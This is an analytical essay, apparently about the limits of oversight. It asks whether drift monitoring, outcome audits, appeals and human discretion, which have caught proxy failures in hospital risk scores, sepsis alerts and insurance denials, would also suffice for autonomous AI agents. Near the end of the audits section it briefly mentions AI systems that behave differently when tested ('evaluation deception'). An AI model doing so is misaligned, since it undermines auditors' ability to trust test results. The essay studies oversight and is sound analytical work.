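# Whether Monitoring and Human Review Suffice for Proxy-Driven Decision Systems but Not for Advanced AI

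## The question and the argument behind it

Hospitals, lenders and public agencies use software to help decide who gets care, credit or closer inspection. The outcomes these institutions care about are usually hard to measure, so the software scores a proxy, something easier to measure that tends to go along with the outcome. Sometimes the proxy doesn't match the outcome, and the institutions rely on monitoring and human review to catch the resulting errors. People disagree about whether the same methods would be enough for AI systems that plan and act on their own.

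A hospital programme gives a simple example of the problem. Health systems in the United States offer chronically ill patients "high-risk care management", which provides specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes how this worked at one large academic hospital. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care over the following year. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile went straight onto the enrolment list. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent their doctors background information and asked whether the programme would help.

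The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care. Need is the *target*, what the people running the system care about. Predicted cost is the *proxy*, the measurable quantity that the system predicts or maximizes in place of the target. Cost was a sensible choice in many ways, since sicker people do cost more on average and insurers record spending carefully. But someone who lives far from a clinic, or can't get time off work, will run up smaller bills than an equally sick neighbour, and software that predicts bills correctly will rank that person lower. The difference between what serves the proxy and what serves the target is the *proxy gap*. At this hospital the gap disadvantaged Black patients, who were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, and predicting cost more accurately would not have closed it.

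Proxies are common, mostly for good reason. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare, and points out that a proxy lets people make decisions when what they value is too complicated to measure. A proxy can differ from its target by leaving out part of what matters or by giving the right factors the wrong weights. It can also measure something else that correlates with the target, as medical spending does, since hospitals don't value high spending on patients for its own sake.

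A gap like the hospital's can exist before anyone tries to influence the proxy. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens once someone does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the 1975 original, which warns that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", where "target" means the proxy people aim at, not the thing it stands for. Oliver Braganza, who studies such failures, gives a colonial example in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). The French government of Hanoi paid citizens for each rat tail they handed in, and tails stopped being a fair measure of dead rats. People soon saw rats without tails in the city, presumably left alive to breed, and some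 residents set up rat farms.

Despite its name, the law describes a tendency. Braganza adds that the pressure on a measure does not necessarily make it useless, and Neth notes that proxy and target can sometimes reach their maximum together. How far the proxy diverges from the target depends partly on how strongly the system optimizes the proxy, which is one reason to distinguish systems that score cases from systems that act.

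### Decision systems and autonomous agents

A *proxy-driven decision system* consists of a model and a rule that together score cases on a proxy and use the scores to allocate, approve, deny, rank or flag. In the hospital, the model predicted cost, and the rule was the pair of percentile cut-offs. An *autonomous agent* is different. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents as systems that can take complex, goal-directed action across several domains with limited external control. A current example is Dots, a line of always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that they pursue a user's goals across apps and manage projects as the projects change.

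The contrast rests on three features, which Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls action space, goal complexity and autonomy. Action space is the range of things a system can do. The hospital's system could put a patient forward for enrolment, refer the patient to a doctor, or do neither. An agent's range depends on the tools its owners connect to it, and a tool that operates a web browser or runs arbitrary code allows an enormous number of actions. Stein tracked public tools for agents and found that the share of use involving tools that change something outside the agent, such as by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

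Goal complexity concerns planning. The hospital's model made one calculation per patient and did not plan a series of actions. An agent breaks a goal into steps, carries them out over time and revises them when something changes. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) adds a related mark of agency called underspecification, which means that the designers supply a goal without spelling out how to reach it.

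The remaining feature, autonomy, is whether the system acts without approval, and the contrast here is not entirely clear-cut. The hospital's software automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile, while OpenAI requires a user's explicit consent before Dots changes a password or permanently deletes data. Whether a system needs approval depends largely on its configuration, which people change as they get used to the system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. A missing approval step therefore doesn't make a system an agent by itself. An agent combines a wide range of actions, planning, and freedom to carry out the plan.

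All of these features come in degrees. *Advanced AI* means systems that have them to a high degree. Such systems plan and act over long tasks with little human direction, and they perform at least as well as experts.

### The four remedies

Institutions have four main ways to catch the errors of a proxy-driven decision system, and some are official policy. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a legal briefing, lists seven minimum practices for "high-impact" uses of AI by US federal agencies, including ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a route to remedies or appeals.

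*Drift monitoring* continuously checks a running system's inputs, outputs or accuracy for change. It compares the system's predictions with the proxy, which for the hospital is cost. If a new insurance plan changed what patients spent, monitoring would show the predictions becoming less accurate. It would not reveal that cost was a poor guide to need as long as the predictions of cost stayed accurate.

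An *outcome audit* checks the system's decisions against a measure of the target other than the proxy. An auditor at the hospital might count the chronic illnesses of the patients the software selected and those it passed over. This can expose the proxy gap itself, but only the part that the auditor's measure captures, since that measure is also a proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that there is no single precise way to measure health.

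*Appeals* and *human discretion* correct single cases. In an appeal, an affected person asks for a decision to be reviewed and possibly reversed, so appeals reach errors that the person has noticed. Discretion is the power of an official or professional to depart from the system's output in a particular case. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient has been putting off treatment can correct a score that is too low. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out this power in the EU's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The same article warns of *automation bias*, the tendency of reviewers to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Neither a successful appeal nor a doctor's exception changes the model, so the next patient in the same position gets the same score.

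### What it takes to suffice

Remedies *suffice* for a system when people find and fix the proxy gap before the harm exceeds a stated tolerance, and can repair the harm done by then. Remedies can therefore fail because nobody notices the gap, the fix comes too late, or the harm is permanent.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, consider much the same factors. They treat the ability to detect failures as the one essential requirement for oversight. They then ask whether people can reverse the action or at least repair its consequences, and whether harm occurs faster than people can understand the problem and react. Where nothing better is available, they suggest multiplying the coverage, detection and remediation rates as a rough metric. For example, if reviewers look at 80% of decisions, spot half of the errors among them and correct 90% of the errors they spot,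 review corrects 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of all errors.

Whether 36% is enough depends on how the other 64% affect people. Suppose two systems are each wrong in 2% of cases and each audited yearly. One screens card payments for fraud, and the bank can often reverse a bad transaction. The other sets drug doses, and nobody can reverse a fatal overdose. A yearly audit might well be enough for the payment system but not for the dosing system, even though the two are equally accurate. The hospital programme falls somewhere between them. A patient whom the software passes over this year can join next year, but these programmes exist mainly to prevent sudden deteriorations in health, and enrolling later won't restore what a patient loses by suffering one while waiting.

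Whether a remedy is sufficient thus depends on the stakes. The law treats sufficiency similarly, since Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Manheim and Homewood think that developers alone cannot define what counts as sufficient. They want developers to argue, for each risk, that their methods are adequate, and they do not accept that having a human in the loop is enough to show this.

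### The argument and where people leave it

With these terms in place the argument is short:

1. The four remedies keep the errors of today's proxy-driven decision systems tolerable.
2. They do so because these systems optimize weakly and because the effects spread slowly enough for people to correct them.
3. More capable autonomous systems would remove both conditions.
4. Nothing available to monitoring and review replaces what is lost.

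The conclusion is that monitoring and human review suffice for proxy-driven decision systems but not for advanced AI.

In premise 2, optimizing weakly means moving outcomes only slightly toward high proxy scores, compared with no search at all. The hospital's software, for example, only sorted patients and did nothing to raise anyone's costs. "Slowly enough" means slowly relative to *correction time*, the time from the first harm to a repaired system, including the time people spend deciding what to do.

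The argument depends heavily on premise 2. We can use a good record with hospital scores and loan decisions to judge very different systems only if we know what produced that record and can ask whether the cause will still be present. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it because losing two helpful conditions would matter little if better tools replaced them.

Manheim and Homewood come close to holding the whole position. They are hopeful about supervising limited, well-understood systems, but they caution against relying on oversight or control to make many proposed autonomous systems safe. Their reasons concern understanding, speed and unforeseen risks more than optimization. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) addresses the concern about optimization. It presents as a plausible default for general-purpose AI that continued optimization of a flawed proxy becomes harmful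 at a point nobody can locate beforehand.

A critic could reject premise 1 and hold that the remedies already fail. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) calls the hospital case a canonical proxy failure and notes that it stayed largely invisible until outside researchers audited the system. Such a critic may well agree that review won't be enough for advanced AI, but denies the contrast with proxy-driven systems because they think the hospital needed something better too.

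Others accept the record so far but expect the remedies to work for advanced AI too, so they reject premise 3 or premise 4. Anthropic's view of oversight tends to support this position, since it holds that people need not approve every action as long as they can step in when it matters. In its data, experienced users of Claude Code approved more actions automatically than new users did, but also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%.

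One could also accept that the remedies work today but doubt premise 2's explanation of why. Braganza names competitive markets as one check on proxy failure, because a firm whose internal indicators lead it to make unusable products goes out of business. If such pressure makes managers act on an audit or a series of complaints, then weak optimization and slow spread may have had little to do with the remedies' success. Even if premise 3 were true, the conclusion would not follow without evidence that more capable systems also weaken the market check.

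## Outcome audits and drift monitoring

Outcome audits and drift monitoring are the only two of the four remedies that examine a system across many cases, so they can reveal a fault in the system itself. They check for different faults, so a system can pass one and fail the other.

### An outcome audit from start to finish

Auditors begin by naming the target and finding a second measure of it. They compare that measure across groups of people with equal scores and look for the cause of any difference. One possible cause is the *label*, the quantity a model learns to predict. If the label is the cause, the auditors change it and repeat the comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues followed all these steps with the care-management software.

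Hospitals would like to know who will benefit most from the programme, but that is much harder to estimate than need, so they target need and assume that the neediest patients benefit most. The audit kept this assumption, so it could show whether the software picked out the sickest patients, but not whether those patients gained the most from enrolling.

The researchers took a second measure of need from medical records. They obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015, linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, and counted each patient's active chronic conditions.

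If a score measures need, Black and white patients with the same score should be equally sick on average. In symbols, E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white], where H is health, R is the risk score and E is the average. But in the patients' records, at the 97th percentile, where the software put patients forward automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, kidney function and blood sugar at the same scores. Earlier studies associate the difference in blood sugar alone with a 30% difference in death rates.

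To estimate the effect on places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which would not be available to any software in advance. A repaired system would therefore probably not reach 46.5%, but the figure does show how large the disparity was.

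Doctors reviewed the patients above the 55th percentile and could have made up some of the difference, but they made up very little. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

To find the cause, the researchers repeated the comparison with cost in place of health, and the disparity almost vanished. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The software predicted its label, cost, about equally well for both groups. The disparity came from the link between cost and health. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They generated less spending on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

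To test the effect of changing the label, the researchers trained three models in the same way on the same hospital's data, using two thirds of the sample for training and the rest for testing. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost made the model modestly worse at identifying patients with high costs. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%.

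After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the test on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

That is a large improvement, though the second test probably overstated it somewhat. The new label included health, and the test counted chronic conditions, so the model had learned to predict something close to what the test measured. Blood tests that were not part of the label would have been a stricter check.

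### What changed in the products

The day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the software. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, the regulators told the company to prove that the algorithm wasn't racially biased or stop using it. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies the product as Impact Pro and reports that Optum was working with the researchers to fix it.

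It is not publicly clear whether hospitals received that repair. Obermeyer and colleagues said they hoped to include the new label in a future round of development. Their experiment shows that the manufacturer could fix most of the problem, which is weaker evidence for premise 1 than a fix in daily use would be.

At least one other company has used the audit method. Milliman (2020) applied the same definition of bias to two diagnosis-based risk models for Medicare patients and found no sign of bias. The company was testing its own product, but the definition is public and precise enough for an outsider with the data to repeat the test.

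Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports that UnitedHealth defended the model by saying it predicted cost very well, which was its purpose. The researchers had also found that it predicted cost well, so drift monitoring of the cost predictions would not have caught the problem.

Even with health data, a drift monitor would have missed this disparity, because it detects change and the disparity was there from the start. A baseline taken from the first year would already have included Black patients who were sicker than white patients with the same scores. To raise an alarm, the monitor would have needed a fixed standard, such as equal health at equal scores, and checking that standard every month amounts to repeating an outcome audit.

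### What drift monitoring does catch

Models learn from past data, but the world they describe changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides these changes into three kinds. Let X be a model's inputs and Y the outcome it predicts.

- *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the link from inputs to outcomes, P(Y | X), stays the same. A hospital that starts to serve an older population is an example.
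- *Label shift* is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y), while patients with a given outcome look the same as before. Flu becomes more common every winter, but its symptoms don't change.
- *Concept drift* is a change in the link itself, P(Y | X). New medical guidelines can mean that patients with the same test results now have different outcomes.

In a proxy-driven system Y is usually the proxy.

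The usual tests compare a sample from before release with a later one and calculate how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both came from the same distribution. For a single input such as age, analysts often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. The Mann-Whitney test checks whether values in one sample tend to be higher than in the other. For many inputs at once, analysts can use maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two whole distributions. CUSUM control charts add up small deviations over time, so the total eventually crosses a threshold if a slight shift persists.

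A change in the inputs may do no harm, so Dolin and colleagues recommend a separate test of performance once a shift appears. The owners choose τ, the largest drop in performance they would accept, and test whether M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is performance before release and M₁ is performance now. If the drop exceeds τ, they look for the patients most affected, because a good average can hide a sharp decline in one group. A hospital that ran 100 such tests at the 5% level would expect about five false alarms even if nothing had changed, so it needs to correct for the number of tests.

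Some drift is slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed about one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it than it had on patients from the earlier period. Ward staff would struggle to notice such a decline from memory, but a monitor with enough recorded outcomes could detect it.

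### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis early. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it several times an hour, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model has had both sudden drift and a proxy gap.

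The sepsis model's alert rate drifted when the pandemic began. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients flagged per day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many.

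This quick response was possible because anyone can count alerts without waiting to learn who had sepsis. But the study did not measure accuracy, and a count alone can't show whether the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and even a perfectly accurate model would have flagged a larger share of them.

The proxy gap predated the pandemic. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes how researchers there tested Epic's model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis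 while raising alerts in 18% of hospitalizations, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 review for clinicians. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Much of the discrepancy came from the label. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis. Hospitals wanted it to find cases clinicians hadn't recognized yet. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides were using different definitions.

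In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's score depended on predictions it made after staff could have known the patient had sepsis. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, leaving out more of those predictions each time.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
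|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before staff ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model did slightly worse than guessing when a warning would have been most useful, though this may be partly because early predictions have less data to draw on. Monitoring could still have misled a hospital. If it had compared all of the scores with the final diagnoses, it would have seen an AUROC of 0.87 and had no reason to worry.

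Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adjusts to each hospital's patients and, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

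So outside scrutiny exposed a serious proxy gap, and a much better product followed. This supports premise 1, with some reservations. Staff using the new version would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The new version also reached hospitals slowly. More than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original in August 2025, seven years after the first release and about four years after the Michigan validation.

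### How long detection takes

Even a well-run monitor needs time to collect evidence. Suppose a tool has a *precision* of 30%, meaning that 30% of the patients it flags turn out to have the condition it is meant to detect. One day its precision falls to 24%. Each week the hospital adds 40 flagged patients to the group whose outcomes it will record, but each outcome takes 90 days to become known, as it would if the tool predicted readmission within 90 days.

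The hospital wants a test with 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula for comparing a proportion with a known baseline gives the number of outcomes it needs:

n = [1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.84 × √(0.24 × 0.76)]² ÷ (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 440

The 1.96 and the 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. At 40 patients a week, the hospital needs 11 weeks to flag 440 patients and another 13 weeks for the last outcomes to arrive. Detection takes about 24 weeks, during which the tool flags 960 patients, about 58 more of them wrongly than it would have before the change.

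A hospital with ten times as many patients would collect the 440 cases in little more than a week, but it would still wait 13 weeks for the outcomes, so detection would take about 14 weeks. Smaller declines take far longer to detect. If precision fell only to 27%, the original hospital would need about 1,800 outcomes. At 40 a week, detection would take 58 weeks, including the 13-week wait. These figures cover only detection, the first part of correction time.

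Dolin and colleagues suggest speeding this up by testing repeatedly as outcomes come in, with suitable corrections, and by choosing the most informative cases to investigate. They also mention surrogate labels, which are quicker stand-ins for the true outcome. For example, a hospital might use readmission within a week instead of within 90 days. This would remove most of the delay but add another proxy, which would itself differ from the true outcome.

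### How often anyone checks

Estimates of how much monitoring occurs vary widely, partly because they count different things. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release, even though the agency's guidance stresses continuing evaluation. They describe existing checks as manual, sporadic, and often based on average performance. *From Algorithm to Bedside* also states that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated once in use.

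Hospitals report a more favourable picture. In a 2024 national survey, 79% of US hospitals that used predictive AI said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% said they had done so for most or all. This is compatible with the figure for manufacturers, since a hospital can monitor a product whose manufacturer has no plan to. But the survey relied on hospitals' own reports, and monitoring could mean anything from a full statistical programme to an occasional look at a dashboard.

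What the monitoring measures also matters. The sample plan in *SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, is stricter than common practice. It calls for quarterly reviews of accuracy, both overall and within subgroups, and requires a new validation if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10%. These are sensible checks for drift, but if they had been applied to the care-management software with cost as the outcome, they might not have flagged anything.

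Complaints are no substitute for this kind of checking. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), user complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own for generative AI in health. The care-management case suggests the same is true of simpler systems, because a patient whom the software passed over would have had no way of knowing that a healthier patient had received a higher score.

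### What both methods need

Auditors and monitors both need a measure of the target that is independent of the system. Medical records served this purpose for the care-management software, but sepsis is harder to measure independently. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, as Wong, Currey and colleagues applied them, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the new version's accuracy, although sepsis rates at the four sites stayed close to their historical levels.

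The distortion can also go the other way. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines cases where clinicians respond to a prediction by preventing the outcome. A correct warning then looks like a false alarm, and a useful model can appear to be getting worse. Retraining the model on those records would pass the distortion on to the next version.

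Both methods also need large numbers of similar cases. The comparison at equal scores used about 100,000 patient-years of data for two groups, and the worked example needed 440 outcomes to detect a single change. Combining data from several hospitals can help, but only if the hospitals are alike. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. If a system's decisions are rare or all different from one another, auditors have too few similar cases to average.

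Audits also require access to data, which is often missing. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, its scores, the label and the patients' later health, and they point out that outside researchers can rarely get all of this for a commercial product. Epic's model was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when the Michigan team carried out what, according to Fierce Healthcare, it described as the first independent validation. Privacy rules and incompatible systems may prevent even willing organizations from combining their data.

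Finally, the system must behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. The care-management software met this condition automatically because it applied one fixed calculation to every patient's claims, so its past scores were a fair guide to its future ones. A manufacturer that knows the test in advance can tune a product to pass it, but auditors can respond by choosing a different measure. A system that itself behaved differently under test would be harder to audit. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) lists such "evaluation deception" among the hidden risks of modern AI. Auditors could still check what such a system had done, but a good test result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do next.

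## Appeals and human discretion

Unlike audits and monitors, appeals and human discretion can correct a mistake within days and can use facts that aren't in any dataset. But they depend on particular people to notice that a decision is wrong, and on someone with authority to change it.

### What has to happen for an appeal to work

An appeal repairs a system only if several conditions are met. The person must learn of the decision, understand the grounds for it, and have the means to challenge it. The challenge must reach a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision. The organization must then use the reversal to fix whatever caused the mistake.

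American health insurance has some of the best recent figures on appeals. Before paying for an expensive scan or a stay in a nursing facility, insurers often require *prior authorization*, in which the doctor submits a request and the insurer decides whether the care is medically necessary. Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older people, handles tens of millions of these requests a year. Insurers use software for part of the work. The published figures combine decisions by people and machines, so they are evidence about appeals but not about how often algorithms go wrong.

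A doctor whose request is refused at least learns of the refusal, but many patients don't know they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). In other systems, people may not know a decision was made, as with the patients the care-management software passed over.

Understanding the grounds for a decision can be harder. Some Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use, partly in response to a national scandal over childcare benefits. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one city's entry for a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. They held workshops and interviews with eight people from the city's staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices. The participants identified hazards that the register did not reveal, including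 that people might be unable to contest a wrongful decision. De Troya and colleagues point out that people can often tell that a system has harmed them without technical or legal knowledge, but tend to need it to make their case.

Contesting a decision also takes time, money and stamina. The Los Angeles Times describes Amy Smith, a teacher with a rare bile duct cancer, whose insurer paid for tests to see whether she could have a liver transplant and then refused the transplant several times. She won with help from a company that uses AI to write appeal letters. To qualify, she had needed to stay stable for at least six months without the tumour spreading beyond her liver, so a longer dispute could have left her unable to have the operation even if she had eventually won.

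Who reviews an appeal also matters. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent body. Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and the Affordable Care Act marketplace have no such step. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace. KFF cites a suggestion by federal inspectors that the prospect of outside review makes insurers review their own denials more carefully. That is plausible, although the three markets differ in many other ways.

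### Reversal rates and error rates

The share of appeals that succeed does not measure how often the original decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency issues 100,000 denials and 10,000 of them are wrong. Only 5% of the wrongly denied people appeal, which makes 500 appeals, and 80% of those succeed. Reviewers correct 400 errors and leave the other 9,600 in place. The reversal rate is 80%, but only 10% of the denials were wrong, and appeals corrected only 4% of those errors.

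If 1,000 of the denials were wrong, or 50,000, and everything else stayed the same, reviewers would correct 40 errors in the first case and 2,000 in the second, but the reversal rate would be 80% in both. The rate can also change when the number of errors stays the same. If 1,000 people whom the agency had rightly refused also appealed and lost, it would drop to 400 out of 1,500, or 27%. The reversal rate depends mostly on who appeals and how strong their cases are.

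The Medicare Advantage figures look a lot like the example. The first row of the table comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which has the latest full counts. The row on nursing facilities comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG).

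| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | KFF |
| Standard requests to six large insurers, 2025 | 12% | Insurers need not report this | 67% | KFF |
| Skilled nursing facilities, 19 organizations, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | HHS OIG |

The fall from 80.7% to 67% may not be a real decline, since the 2025 figure excludes urgent requests and smaller insurers. In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Appeals changed the outcome of 9.3% of these denials (the appeal rate times the reversal rate), or roughly 380,000. Patients and doctors did not contest about 3.6 million others, and the appeals data can't show how many of those were wrong.

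Finding out how many denials are wrong requires checking a random sample of all denials, including the uncontested ones. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* examines such a sample, 250 denials by 15 large organizations from one week in June 2019, and estimates that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Patients appealed 7.5% of denials that year and won more than 80% of the time, by KFF's count. So out of every 100 denials, about 13 were wrong under the rules, patients contested seven or eight, and insurers reversed about six. Even if every reversal had corrected one of the 13, roughly half of the wrongful denials would have stood.

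The true share was probably worse, because many reversals correct other kinds of problems. In *Half of Denials Get Reversed*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, an executive at one Illinois practice estimated that about 60% of the appeals the practice won concerned administrative problems such as missing records. Some of these denials may have been reasonable given the documents the insurer had, but others may not have been, since the inspectors found insurers asking for more documentation when the existing records were sufficient.

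Reversal rates also vary in ways that make little sense if they measure error. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that insurers refused 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% of those for inpatient rehabilitation. On appeal, they overturned 36% and 43% of these denials, respectively, compared with 95% for nursing facilities, according to MedCity News (2026). Read as error rates, these figures would imply that insurers' denials were wrong most often for nursing facilities, where they refused few requests, and least often for long-term care hospitals, where they refused most.

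A very high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of the nursing-facility requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials that patients appealed. The HHS OIG inspectors recommended that the federal agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), regularly collect data on each request, including the service and the contractor. This would let CMS trace reversals to a cause. CMS did not explicitly accept or reject the inspectors' other recommendations, which included addressing problems in the initial reviews.

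The 2019 sample helped change the rules. The inspectors traced some wrongful denials to insurers' own clinical criteria, such as a requirement that patients have an X-ray before a more advanced scan. An earlier X-ray is easy to check and tends to accompany a real need for the scan, but it is an imperfect proxy because some patients need the scan without it. According to WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026), CMS responded to findings like these with a rule that Medicare Advantage coverage may not be more restrictive than original Medicare. The rule applied from 2024, nearly five years after the denials in the sample. By then insurers had been reversing most appealed denials for years. For premise 1, this means that appeals help the people who make them, but an institution that relies on appeals to find a systematic fault may wait a long time.

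### Three jobs for a reviewer

A doctor, judge or caseworker with discretion sees the system's output before it takes effect and can depart from it without anyone having to complain. But "human review" can refer to three separate jobs, and a reviewer may do one well and another badly.

A human reviewer has three jobs. The first is to catch errors, such as a risk score that is too low because a database failed to return someone's records. The second is to weigh facts that the model lacks, such as what a worried neighbour said on the phone, since the score may be correct only for the data it uses. The third is to be the person who answers for the decision.

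Rules often make someone accountable for a decision without ensuring that the person questions the software. According to WTOP News, software is not allowed to deny a Medicare Advantage claim without a clinician's involvement. That gives patients someone to hold accountable, but the clinician might agree with the software every time. Operators can also feel less accountable because the automation seems to be in charge, an effect described as a "moral buffer" in earlier work cited in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019).

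Automation bias takes two forms. In an *omission error* the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no flag, and in a *commission error* the reviewer acts on a flag despite evidence against it. The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to ignore a system's advice after seeing it go wrong, even when the advice is better than one's own judgement.

### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

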